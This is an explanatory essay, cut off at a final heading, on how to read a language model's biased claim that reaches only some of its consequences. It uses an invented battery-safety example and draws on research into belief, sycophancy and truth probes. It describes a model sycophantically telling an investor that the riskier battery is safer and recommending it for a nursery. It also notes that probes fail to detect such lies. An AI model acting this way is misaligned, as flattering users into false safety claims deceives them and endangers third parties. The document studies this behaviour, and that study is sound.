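# Fragmented, in-between or shallow: how to read a language model's biased claim that spreads to only some of its consequences

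## What it means for a biased claim to spread only partway

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People who work with these programs often speak of what a model believes, and some of the vocabulary of AI safety depends on this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers define deception, sycophancy (going along with the user's view) and scheming in terms of a model's beliefs and intentions. The word "belief" is hard to apply when a model makes a false or slanted claim and then gives some answers that fit the claim and others that contradict it. Philosophers have long argued over people who behave this way, and their theories describe the model in competing ways.

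In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, make home batteries. Over ten years, 6 in every 10,000 Alder batteries catch fire, compared with 3 in every 10,000 Birch batteries. When a user simply asks which battery catches fire less often, the model answers Birch. When another user mentions having invested a lot of money in Alder and then asks whether its battery catches fire less often than Birch's, the model answers that it does and that Alder is safer.

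"Alder is safer" is a biased claim here, meaning that something other than evidence pushed the model to make it. The remark about the investment is the cue that pushed it. To find out how far the claim reaches, a tester makes five copies of the conversation and adds a different question to each, so that no answer can influence another. The tester then asks the same five questions after a conversation without the remark. Each question concerns a consequence of the claim, which is a further answer or action we would expect of anyone who believed it. Suppose these are the results.

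| Consequence | Answer without the cue | Answer with the cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed question: does Birch's battery catch fire less often than Alder's? | Yes | No | Shifted |
| Fair ten-year insurance premium, at $100,000 of damage per fire | Alder $60, Birch $30 | Alder $60, Birch $30 | Unchanged |
| Expected fires in 10,000 homes over ten years | Alder 6, Birch 3 | Alder 6, Birch 3 | Unchanged |
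| Battery to fit in a nursery school | Birch | Alder | Shifted |
| Criticism of a text that calls Alder safer | Marks the claim as false | Marks the claim as false | Unchanged |

This is partial spread, where the biased claim shifts the model's answers on some consequences but not others. The model would put an Alder battery in a building full of small children while rating it as twice the fire risk. The column without the cue matters as much as the column with it, because the model might have picked Alder for the nursery anyway, for its cost or size, and then the choice would not be evidence about the claim.

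Researchers have observed this partial spread in real models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which gravity follows an inverse-cube law (the true law is inverse-square). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Researchers have studied the question since at least 2021, when Hase, Kozareva and colleagues reported in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that their small models' answers followed an implication 86% of the time in the forward direction, but only 17% of the time in reverse, from a false consequence back to a false premise.

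### What must follow and what probably follows

Someone who believes the claim is not equally committed to all five consequences. If Alder's battery catches fire less often than Birch's, then Birch's does not catch fire less often than Alder's. This is strict entailment, so it holds whatever else is true of batteries. The order of the expected fires follows just as strictly, because each number is the fire rate multiplied by 10,000. A fair premium is the chance of a fire times the damage, so Alder's is 0.0006 × $100,000 = $60. The order of the premiums follows only because the question fixes the same damage for both makes.

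The nursery case is different because believing that Alder is safer makes choosing it likely but doesn't require it. Someone who sincerely believes this might still choose Birch because it is easier to shut off or because the fire brigade knows it better. The link is weaker still when the task is to criticize a text that makes the claim. Someone who believes the claim normally wouldn't object to it, but could still object that the text cites no source for it.

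Degrees of belief make the difference exact. These are numbers for how confident a believer is, running, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, set out, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. Write b(P) for the degree of belief in a claim P. If P strictly entails Q, a coherent believer's b(Q) is at least as high as b(P). For a consequence that P only makes likely, the rule is a weighted average:

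b(Q) = b(Q if P) × b(P) + b(Q if not P) × (1 − b(P))

Let P be "Alder is safer" and Q be "Alder is the better choice for the nursery", and suppose a believer gives Q a 0.7 chance if P is true and 0.1 if it is false. If the remark about the investment raises b(P) from 0.2 to 0.6, then b(Q) rises from 0.22 to 0.46. The believer now leans towards thinking Alder safer but can still lean towards Birch for the nursery without inconsistency. For the reversed question, however, a b(P) of 0.6 means the degree of belief that Birch is safer can be at most 0.4. An unchanged answer to the reversed question would therefore be much stronger evidence that the claim failed to spread than an unchanged answer about the nursery, which is only weak evidence.

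To measure a model's degree of belief in P, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model whether P is the case, adding up the probability it gives to all the ways of assenting, and dividing by the total probability of assenting or dissenting. A model that puts 0.45 on "yes", 0.30 on "no" and the rest on evasions would have a degree of belief of 0.45 / 0.75, or 0.6. They call this revealed belief, and they concede that the method fails for a model able to answer contrary to what it believes. That limit is serious here because the dispute is about whether the model's "yes" to the Alder investor expresses a belief.

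### Why people expect beliefs to spread

Two broad ideas of belief dominate the philosophical literature, and both lead us to expect a belief to spread to its consequences. On the representational idea, believing something means having a representation of it stored in the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), the representation must also be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one wants. If a model stored "Alder is safer" but never used it when pricing insurance, the stored claim would be a poor example of a belief.

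On the dispositional view, a belief is a pattern of dispositions: to assent when asked, to show surprise on learning that the claim is false, and to rely on it in one's plans. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes in a discussion of AI agents, emphasises action. On his account, someone who believes P is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy their desires in a world where P and their other beliefs were true. So a head teacher who wants the children safe and believes Alder is safer will tend to fit Alder. On this view, the spread is a large part of having the belief, rather than an effect of it.

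Hofweber and colleagues argue that human beliefs should cohere because they aim to represent a world that contains no contradictions, and that this norm applies even to people who fall short of it. They doubt that it applies to a model that has only been pretrained, because pretraining teaches the model to predict text from the internet and other sources, and that text often contradicts itself. They think the norm begins to apply once developers train the model further to be truthful. Someone who rejects this argument can still use the five questions to describe and predict what the model does, but loses the grounds for calling a mismatch a fault.

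People, too, often sincerely believe something without believing everything that follows from it. One explanation concerns how the mind stores beliefs. If beliefs work like a map, moving a mountain north also changes its distance from the coast and the route to the oasis. If they work like sentences, changing "the peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" changes no other sentence until the thinker infers what else must change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the map picture fits the ease with which one change of mind usually brings many others, while the sentence picture fits the cases where it doesn't. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) hold that nobody's beliefs are perfectly coherent, but that people's are coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful. They would hold models to the same graded standard.

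So partial spread alone cannot show that a model lacks the belief. But a person who hasn't thought a claim through usually accepts a consequence once someone points it out. This suggests a sixth test for the Alder model, which is to show it that "Alder is safer" implies fewer Alder fires in 10,000 homes and see whether it gives up the claim or the fire estimate.

### Bias from the conversation and bias in the weights

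What counts as a fair test depends on where the bias comes from. A model draws on information in its weights and its context window. The weights are numbers set during training, and they stay fixed, or nearly so, while people use the model. After the first round of training, developers change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers. The context window holds the text the model can refer to when it responds, including the conversation so far. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to a "working memory".

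The investor's remark to the Alder model is in the context window, so the bias is context-borne. It disappears when the window is cleared because, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe, a standard model begins every new conversation in the same state. If a developer had instead fine-tuned the model on thousands of Alder brochures, the bias would be trained in, and the model would favour Alder even in a new conversation with someone who had never heard of the company.

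In sycophancy, the model takes a claim from the context, but its tendency to adopt such claims is in the weights. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, define factual sycophancy as a shift from the answer the model would otherwise give towards a user's mistaken and unsupported belief, whether the user states that belief or only hints at it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tracked sycophancy through 13 saved versions of models from 5 families. Before any fine-tuning, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every version that had gone through later training.

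Shapira and colleagues also found, in tests on four frontier models, that a false claim changed answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. They conclude that the model treats the user's word as evidence and gives it too much weight, which complicates the idea that a sycophantic model aims to please. The Alder case avoids some of this difficulty because the investor makes no claim about fires, and owning a stake in a company is hardly evidence about its batteries.

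To test how far a context-borne bias spreads, the tester has to keep the cue in the context window and vary the question or task around it. If the tester opens a new chat and the model answers Birch, that confirms what caused the bias but doesn't show how far the claim had spread. With trained-in bias, testing begins in a new chat, and a different context means a different conversation, with another user, topic or wording. A claim that vanishes in a new chat is therefore expected with the investor's model but would be a striking finding about the model trained on brochures.

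A new chat does not always clear the context, though. Anthropic describes a memory feature that lets Claude write notes in one conversation and get them back at the start of the next, so a tester who wants a clean start has to switch memory off. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems can carry users' mistakes forward. With one system, Zep, the sycophancy rate on a set of moral questions was 24.8% when the assistant had supported the user's misconception earlier and 15.7% when it had pushed back.

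### Looking inside with a truth probe

All the tests so far rely on the model's outputs, whereas a truth probe uses its internal activity. The probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to identify whether the model represents a statement as true.

As a sentence passes through the model, each layer of the computation turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, h. Slocum and colleagues recorded these numbers at layer 35 of a Llama model, at the last piece of each text, for 200 true and false multiple-choice items on general knowledge. They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number in the list so that the score

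σ(w · h + c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

comes out near 1 for the true items and near 0 for the false ones. With the weights w and the constant c fixed, a researcher can feed in the activity for a new statement, such as "Alder's battery catches fire less often than Birch's", and read off a score.

A high probe score means that the activity resembles what the model produces for the true items in the training set. Many other properties correlate with truth in such a set, such as being widely accepted. Herrmann and Levinstein recount that one earlier type of probe fell from over 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts.

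Probes for truth do particularly badly on sycophantic answers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes carried over well between five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on every kind together, including sycophantic lies, did well, so the relevant information is apparently in the model but an ordinary probe misses it. However, they label an answer a lie when the model abandons its earlier, unprompted answer to match the user, which depends on the assumption that the model's belief didn't change.

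The available measures also disagree with one another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked a probe, the model's stated confidence and two other signals through the same conversations, and they moved in different directions after a single reply from the user. In one model, the probe's score rose both when a wrong answer stayed wrong and when it changed to the right one, so the score seemed to follow whichever answer the model settled on. This pattern did not reappear in four other models on held-out questions. These results make it risky to treat any single measure as the model's belief about Alder.

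### Three readings of the Alder result

On the simplest reading, the model's output is shallow, meaning that the investor's remark changed the model's statements about Alder but not its beliefs.

Another reading is that the model does believe Alder is safer, but only in one fragment, a consistent body of information that the model uses when it compares and recommends but not when it calculates or checks. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe this kind of arrangement with an access table, which pairs each condition of use with the information available under it.

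The model may instead be in between believing and not believing the claim, in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's sense. He calls the usual pattern of dispositions for a belief its dispositional stereotype. An in-between model fits that pattern too well for us to say it lacks the belief, but not well enough for us to say it has it.

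## The view that the claim is only a shallow output

The simplest account of the Alder model is that it always believes Birch is safer, whatever it tells the investor. That one belief explains why the premiums, the expected fires and the criticism of someone else's text stayed the same.

The harder part is the two answers that moved, on the reversed question and the nursery school. Anyone who calls the claim a shallow output has to explain why a statement with no belief behind it changed anything else. The model might be saying what pleases the investor, reasoning from a premise it doesn't believe, or following an association between words. Or it might have no beliefs at all. ("Shallow" describes the output here. Schwitzgebel's "superficialism" is a different thing, a theory of what belief is.)

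### Saying what pleases

Suppose the model believes that Birch is safer and also has the goal of pleasing the user. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) raise this possibility in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* when they ask why models answer so differently under different prompts. The variation might come from a stable goal of pleasing people. If so, inconsistent answers would be evidence that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs.

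This version easily explains the shifted answers. An investor who has just heard that Alder is safer won't enjoy hearing that Birch catches fire less often, and would probably like to see an Alder battery in a school. The unchanged answers are harder to explain. A premium of $60 for Alder against $30 for Birch is bad news for the investor, and a model trying to please could have adjusted the figures. Perhaps bad arithmetic is too easy to catch, but that explanation comes after the fact. Shapira and colleagues found that credible outside sources have more influence, which is also hard to explain on this version. A fairer test is to ask for a verdict that only a private grader will see. If the model still believed that Birch is safer, its answer should go back to Birch.

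### Reasoning from a supposition

People often reason from claims they don't believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), supposing a claim means forming a hypothetical representation of it, typically to reason through its consequences. For example, someone might suppose that a certain candidate wins the next election and work out what would happen to the economy.

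A premise of this kind can spread a long way. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, children held a pretend tea party with empty cups. After they saw one cup tip over, they treated that cup as empty and the others as full, although all the cups were equally dry. Tamar Szabó Gendler (2003), in *On the relation between pretense and belief*, names two features of such games. In mirroring, the pretended scene follows the rules of the real one, so a child who upends the teapot expects a wet table in the game. In quarantining, the effects stay inside the game, so the child doesn't expect the actual table to be wet.

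Supposition is a strong rival to belief because it mirrors belief in reasoning. A careful reasoner draws the same conclusions from a premise whether or not she believes it. If the investor's remark leads the model to proceed as though Alder were safer, the reversed answer follows by logic and the nursery recommendation by common sense. Shifted answers alone therefore can't prove belief, however many there are.

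The difference between supposing a claim and believing it has to show elsewhere. In *Book Symposium*, Stock comments on a book by the philosopher Margherita Arcangeli and lists the features of supposition. We can suppose whatever we want, what we suppose doesn't depend on what is true, and inferences between suppositions resemble those between beliefs. So a reasoner can drop a supposition on request, without new evidence. A tester could ask the Alder model, "Leaving aside anything we have been assuming, which battery catches fire less often?" A model that had only supposed the claim should answer Birch at once, while one that believed it should need a reason to change its answer. The Alder model marks the claim as false in another text, which fits supposition well.

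Action is a second way to tell belief from imagination. In the encyclopedia's example, a liar who believes his pants are on fire will try to put the fire out, and one who merely imagines it typically won't. Philosophers disagree, though, about whether imagination ever drives action directly, for instance in pretend play. The nursery answer is some evidence against supposition, because it concerns a real building. But the model only wrote a recommendation, and in a chat a real recommendation differs very little from one made as part of the game. A stronger test would be to give the model a purchasing tool, tell it that the order will go through, and see which battery it buys.

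The insurance answer is a bigger difficulty. Someone who thoroughly supposed that Alder had fewer fires would give it the lower premium, just as the children took the tipped cup to be empty. To explain the unchanged $60, a defender has to say that the calculation ended the pretence, perhaps by sending the model back to the recorded fire rates. That may well be true, but the defender then has to explain when the pretence starts and stops, much as a defender of fragmented belief has to explain when each fragment is active.

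#### What role-play experiments add

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested something close to the supposition reading. The researchers had a Llama model play 15 historical characters, ten real people and five generic types, and picked false claims that each character would have accepted. One claim for Charles Darwin was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. They then measured whether the model stood by the claim when a user asked "Are you sure?" and mentioned that many experts disagree, whether it reasoned from the claim when answering a further question, and how far a truth probe's score rose. They scaled the probe so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

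They compared light fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers with two heavier interventions. The first, Open Character Training, works from a written account of the character's voice and worldview and adds training on the character's reflections about itself. The second produces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad material, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many subjects. They tested the misaligned model on a different set of false claims, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others.

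| Training | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it | Rise in probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light character fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.124 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% | 0.28 (claims about historical evil) |

The lightly trained model played its characters convincingly, giving the character's identity 98.4% of the time. It stood by true claims from the character's era in 64.9% of cases, so it wasn't just giving in whenever a user objected. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character, as an actor might when asked a serious question mid-scene. Prompting alone also left the probe scores largely unchanged. If anything, the 34.5% is low for a supposition, since a child at the tea party would keep up the pretence more consistently.

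This reading starts to fail under the heavier training. A model that usually defends a claim, usually reasons from it and shows a higher probe score looks less and less like one that is only supposing it. So supposition fits the case of the investor's passing remark much better than that of a model that a developer has trained on thousands of Alder brochures.

Another experiment limits what we can conclude from a probe. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a Gemma model's answers to general yes/no questions. They included prompts announcing that it was "opposite day" and asking for reversed answers, so that the probe would not just track whichever answer the prompt called for. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The scores for general science questions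 barely changed, but the scores for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), flipped, so that the factual answers now scored as false. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, the scores changed back and forth with the role. An openly fictional story changed them much less.

Lampinen and colleagues take these swings as a sign of role play rather than a change in belief. If they are right, an unchanged probe score is some evidence that the model is only supposing a claim, but a changed score doesn't show that the model believes the claim, because playing a role can also change the score. The two studies used different models, probes and topics, which may explain why prompting changed the scores so little in one and so much in the other.

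Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Susanna Schellenberg's argument that an actor deeply immersed in a role partly loses track of the pretence and is then somewhere between imagining and believing. Shen-yi Liao and Tyler Doggett reply that borderline cases are a poor reason to merge two attitudes that otherwise function differently. If Schellenberg's argument carries over to models, a long enough conversation could turn a supposition into an in-between belief.

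### A narrow association between words

The investor's remark may only have made approving words more likely to appear near the name "Alder". The comparison and the recommendation leave room for such words, so those answers shift, but the numbers fix each step of the premium and the fire count. If so, the shifts should depend more on a question's wording than on its logical relation to the claim.

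Word associations mislead people too. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) cites the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar slip with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the father's injured son, "that boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models kept giving it even for versions in which the mother had died instead.

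Goldstein and Levinstein mention other results that would fit this version. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" can fail to infer "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. A model trained on the board game Othello may choose its moves using thousands of one-off rules instead of a few general principles.

One could test the idea on the Alder model by describing the nursery's options as "the make with 6 fires in 10,000" and "the make with 3". If the idea is right, the preference should disappear, because there is no company name to prompt approving words. The criticism task already counts against this version, though, because its text contains both "Alder" and "safer" and the model still marks the claim as false.

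Some people would go further and take such patchy answers as evidence that the model has no beliefs about batteries. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. On this strategy, a system with a given capacity should succeed on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails on some, the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes. They object that failures often have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, without direct access to the letters. Likewise, people can fall for the Moses illusion even though they know that Noah built the Ark. An association could distort two of the Alder model's answers without changing its belief about the fire rates.

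### No beliefs to divide

On a more drastic version of this view, the model has no belief about Birch either, so there is no belief that could have failed to spread. The model continues text, and when a customer mentions a large investment, it tends to continue in a way that flatters the investment. That tendency accounts for its answers on the reversed question and the nursery, while other patterns in the training text produce the arithmetic.

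Readers have found support for this view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) by Murray Shanahan, one of Lampinen's co-authors. Shanahan separates the bare model, which only estimates which words are likely to come next, from the system built around it. He argues that predicting the word "Burundi" at the end of a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing where Burundi is. A whole chatbot is at least the sort of thing that could have beliefs, but a simple one cannot check its words against the world. Even in this paper, however, he says he is not arguing that such systems could never, in principle, merit the word "belief".

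Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan responded to readers who had taken him to mean that a chatbot is just a next-word predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. He says that he doesn't hold that reductionist view and that his subject is how we should use words. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word isn't always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. A simple chatbot, for instance, cannot go and see whether a pot is full of water. The word becomes more fitting as a system gains the ability to take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. His argument therefore supports more caution about attributing beliefs to the Alder chatbot than to an agent that can look up the fire records and correct itself.

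Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal states that represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of Othello moves. A probe could read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited that activity to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board, so it was using the representation. This undermines the argument that a system trained to predict text can represent nothing except text.

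Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive on whether these representations guide action as beliefs do. As evidence in favour, they cite coding agents that break a goal into steps, test their work and change plans when something fails. As evidence against, they note that users set these agents' goals, that sessions often begin with no memory, and that small changes of wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. They consider this sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A claim that spreads to only some of its consequences shows a form of the same instability.

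### The argument from economy

All the versions can use the same argument. We already need some explanation of why the model tells the investor that Alder is safer, such as flattery, pretence or association. If that explanation also covers the reversed question and the nursery, a hidden belief that Alder is safer explains nothing more, and we should leave it out.

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions that an argument of this type must meet to show that a mental state is superfluous. The mental and non-mental explanations must compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the non-mental one must be better. "It's only matrix multiplication" usually fails the first condition, since a description of someone's neurons doesn't compete with a description of their beliefs. "It's only predicting the next word" also does badly on the second. It fits any answer the model could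 have given, so it predicts none of them, and simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation only when the two are otherwise equal. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism", the view that we can reasonably ascribe beliefs to models in an undemanding sense of the word while being much more careful about consciousness.

The economy argument is stronger when the local explanation is specific. "The model is flattering the investor" competes with "the model believes Alder is safer", and it makes a prediction about how the model will behave when the investor won't see its output.

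The main reply to the argument is that it leaves out behaviour that belief seems to guide. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) considers people whose behaviour partly fits one set of beliefs and partly fits another, incompatible set. A theorist who allows only one set has to choose between them, and behaviour that doesn't fit the chosen set must be "written off as not actually belief-governed". In one of Egan's cases, the power fails during a film, and the viewer goes upstairs to check email on a computer that runs on the same power. Going upstairs is deliberate and purposeful, so it is hard to dismiss as a reflex, and it makes sense only if the viewer expects the computer to work.

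This reply is stronger the more systematic the shifted answers are. Two shifted answers are easy to explain separately. But suppose a tester adds ten more questions and all ten answers move in the direction that would be right if Alder were safer. If each answer had a separate cause and a 30% chance of moving that way, the chance of all ten doing so would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. The shifts must therefore have a common cause. That cause could be a belief, but it could also be a shared supposition or a steady wish to please, so the reply counts mainly against the idea that each answer shifted because of how its question was worded.

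Egan also warns that a theorist who can posit a new belief state for every question can fit any behaviour, and the beliefs then only redescribe the answers. There should be some pattern of behaviour that would make belief the wrong explanation. For the Alder model, one such pattern would be shifts that stop as soon as the user tells it to drop the assumption.

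## The view that the model has fragmented beliefs

The Alder model may believe both that Alder is safer and that Birch is safer, and use each belief for different tasks. Philosophers who describe people this way usually begin with an example that David Lewis published in 1982. Lewis had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true. Egan imagines how Lewis might have behaved while he held them. When someone asks him which way is north, he points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. In both places he thinks the street and the railway are parallel, so he sets off at right angles to one to reach the other.

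Egan argues that it doesn't help to put all three beliefs in a single, inconsistent set, because Lewis never acts as if he thinks Princeton has an impossible layout. It is hard even to say what someone who thought that would do. Lewis follows one sensible picture of the town on the street and another on the train.

Egan, following Seth Yalcin, describes belief as an atlas we steer by rather than a single map. Each page, or fragment, is internally consistent, and the believer uses different pages in different circumstances. Both of Lewis's pages show the street and the railway as parallel, so that belief always guides him, but which direction he takes to be north depends on the page.

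The Alder model also seems to switch between two sets of beliefs about fires. It recommends a battery for the nursery like someone who thinks Alder is safer, but prices the insurance like someone who knows it isn't. If it held a single contradictory set of beliefs, we might expect it to hesitate over the nursery or produce a confused premium.

### Information that serves some purposes and not others

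People can also use a piece of information for one task but not another, even when nothing else they believe contradicts it. In one of Egan's cases, someone asks Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says she doesn't know. Asked whether the child's name was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions call for the same information, but a high degree of belief fits only her "yes" and a low one fits only her hesitation, so no single degree explains both answers.

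The power-cut case shows the difference between ignorance and failing to use what one knows. A film viewer goes upstairs to use a computer that has no electricity, and may slap their forehead when it doesn't start. If someone had asked them whether a computer needs electricity, they would have found the question silly. They knew that it does, but didn't use that knowledge when they decided to go upstairs.

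Egan adapts a third case from Robert Stalnaker. Ron plays expert chess while giving the people around him sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He does both at once, so his surroundings alone can't determine which beliefs guide him, and a description of Ron has to mention the task as well. A description of the Alder model must also mention the task, because the investor's remark stays in the context window through all five tests but only some of the answers change.

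### Filling in an access table

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, offer a way to represent a fragmented mind. They compare an ordinary phone book with one sorted by number. Both contain the same listings, but early computer hackers valued the second because it let them find the name behind a number at once. Memory can also make information easier to retrieve in one direction than in the other. In their example, Jack hears the name "Beatrice Ogden" and immediately says that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't recall her name.

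An access table lists the kinds of situation in which a subject has to answer or choose, which Elga and Rayo call elicitation conditions. Beside each condition, it gives the information, true or false, that the subject can use immediately there. We can predict what the subject will do by combining the table with the subject's desires. In each condition, the subject should act in the way that would satisfy those desires if the information in that row were correct.

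For the Alder model, a short table covers all the results.

| Condition of use | Information available | Answers it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| The user has a stake in Alder and wants a comparison or a recommendation | Alder's battery catches fire less often than Birch's | The original claim, the reversed question, the nursery school |
| The user has a stake in Alder and wants a calculation or a check of a text | In 10,000 homes over ten years, Alder has 6 fires and Birch 3 | The premiums, the expected fires, the criticism of the text |
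| The user has mentioned no stake | In 10,000 homes over ten years, Alder has 6 fires and Birch 3 | Every answer given without the cue |

In Elga and Rayo (2021), *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each row holds a full set of degrees of belief, which the authors write as a probability function P_c for condition c. Their rule is that a subject in condition c should choose the option with the highest expected value according to P_c. Suppose that in the top row the model gives a 0.9 chance to the fire rates being the other way round, so that Alder has 3 fires and Birch 6, and a 0.1 chance to the true rates. The number of fires it expects in 10,000 homes is then

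Alder: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3
Birch: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7

A model that wants few fires will put Alder in the nursery. In the middle row it assigns zero probability to the reversed rates, so it expects 6 and 3 fires and sets the premiums at $60 and $30. Each answer is reasonable given its own row. Elga and Rayo take this idea from Stalnaker, who held that all of a person's actions may be rational even if no single conception of the world guides them all.

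Saying that the model believes both claims leaves out which claim guides which task. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men from police line-ups but helps a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless one. A second witness does the reverse. "Believes that he had a beard and believes that he didn't" describes both witnesses equally well, although they behave in opposite ways. Likewise, a model that gave Alder the lower premium but fitted Birch in the nursery would "believe both", and only the table distinguishes it from ours.

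Egan thinks a complete model must also list, for each fragment, the kinds of evidence that change it. If every new fact updated every fragment, the fragments would become alike and the division would disappear. So if the investor uploads an official fire report, we can't tell from the table above whether it will correct the recommendation or affect only the premiums, which were already right.

The table also doesn't specify what produces the pattern. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only that a book ships quickly, not whether the seller stocked it or printed it on demand. Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that two creatures share a piece of information even if their minds work in completely different ways. This makes the tables easy to apply to a language model, but it also means we can learn little about the model's internal workings from a table that fits well.

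### A theory of how the mind stores fragments

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) make the bolder claim that fragments are real parts of human memory and not just a convenient description. They propose five theses that oppose the common picture of a single web in which each belief connects to all the others.

| Thesis | Fragmented storage | Single web |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The mind keeps information in separate stores and can open each on its own | All beliefs share one store |
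| Inconsistency | A contradiction forces a revision within a fragment, but need not do so between fragments | Any change of belief makes all the others adjust to stay consistent |
| Locality | New information normally updates one fragment at a time | Revision takes account of the whole set of beliefs |
| Redundancy | Several fragments can hold copies of the same belief | The store holds one copy of each belief |
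| Multiple resistance | The beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change | The beliefs whose loss would force the most other changes are the hardest to change |

Bendaña and Mandelbaum draw three predictions from the theses. People should often hold inconsistent information. Changing a feature of their surroundings that is irrelevant to the task should change what they can recall and use. The beliefs that most resist evidence should be those that people identify with, such as "I am a good person", whereas the web-of-belief view predicts that beliefs about logic and arithmetic should resist it most.

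Their clearest evidence for the second prediction comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, experimenters ring the bell without giving food until the dog stops salivating. When they take the dog back to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again, with no further training. The same effect occurs in people, and researchers have found it even after 160 trials of unlearning. On the fragment theory, the unlearning changed only the fragment active in the second room and left the original one intact.

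An experiment on misinformation comes closer to the Alder case. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth said that the room where the fire started contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth withdrew this. After a ten-minute distraction, they answered questions about the fire. Of those who had seen the correction, 90% still mentioned the paint or the cylinders, for instance by blaming "burning paint" for the toxic fumes. Yet over 90% of them could recall the correction when asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original report and its correction, and that which belief they used depended on the type of question. But a participant who needed a cause for the fumes and had no other might instead have guessed paint without believing it.

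Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite experiments in which the average of one person's two guesses at an unknown quantity, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, was more accurate than either guess alone. The advantage grew when the guesses were three weeks apart. If people drew on all their information each time, the second guess should only add noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that each guess came from a different fragment. Sommer and Lombrozo object in *Do Whales Have Hair?* that a guess about something a person hardly knows may not express a belief.

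Sommer and Lombrozo looked for contradictions in more ordinary knowledge. They asked 500 people sets of three questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. When the question about whales' hair came first, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers across the sets. When the general fact came first, the figure fell to 8%. Sommer and Lombrozo don't think fragments are needed to explain this. Checking every belief against every other would take an impossible amount of computation, so we should expect inconsistency, and people remove it only among the beliefs they have in mind together. The three whale questions also share a topic, so if fragments follow topics, one fragment should hold all three answers and keep them consistent.

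This is a good reason not to infer fragments from inconsistency alone. But we also have to explain why a remark from the user switches some of the Alder model's answers and leaves others in place. A failure to compare beliefs doesn't explain this, whereas fragmentation might.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest how fragments become active and merge, though they admit this part is speculative. Each fragment has a heading, usually the place where the person learned its contents. Someone who learns a word in a café, for example, will recall it faster when reminded of the café. If two fragments with contradictory contents become active together, they merge, and the weaker belief is lost or moves elsewhere. So if the investor's model had such fragments, putting its recommendation next to its own fire figures should make it drop the weaker of the two or move it elsewhere.

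### Compartments that a motive keeps apart

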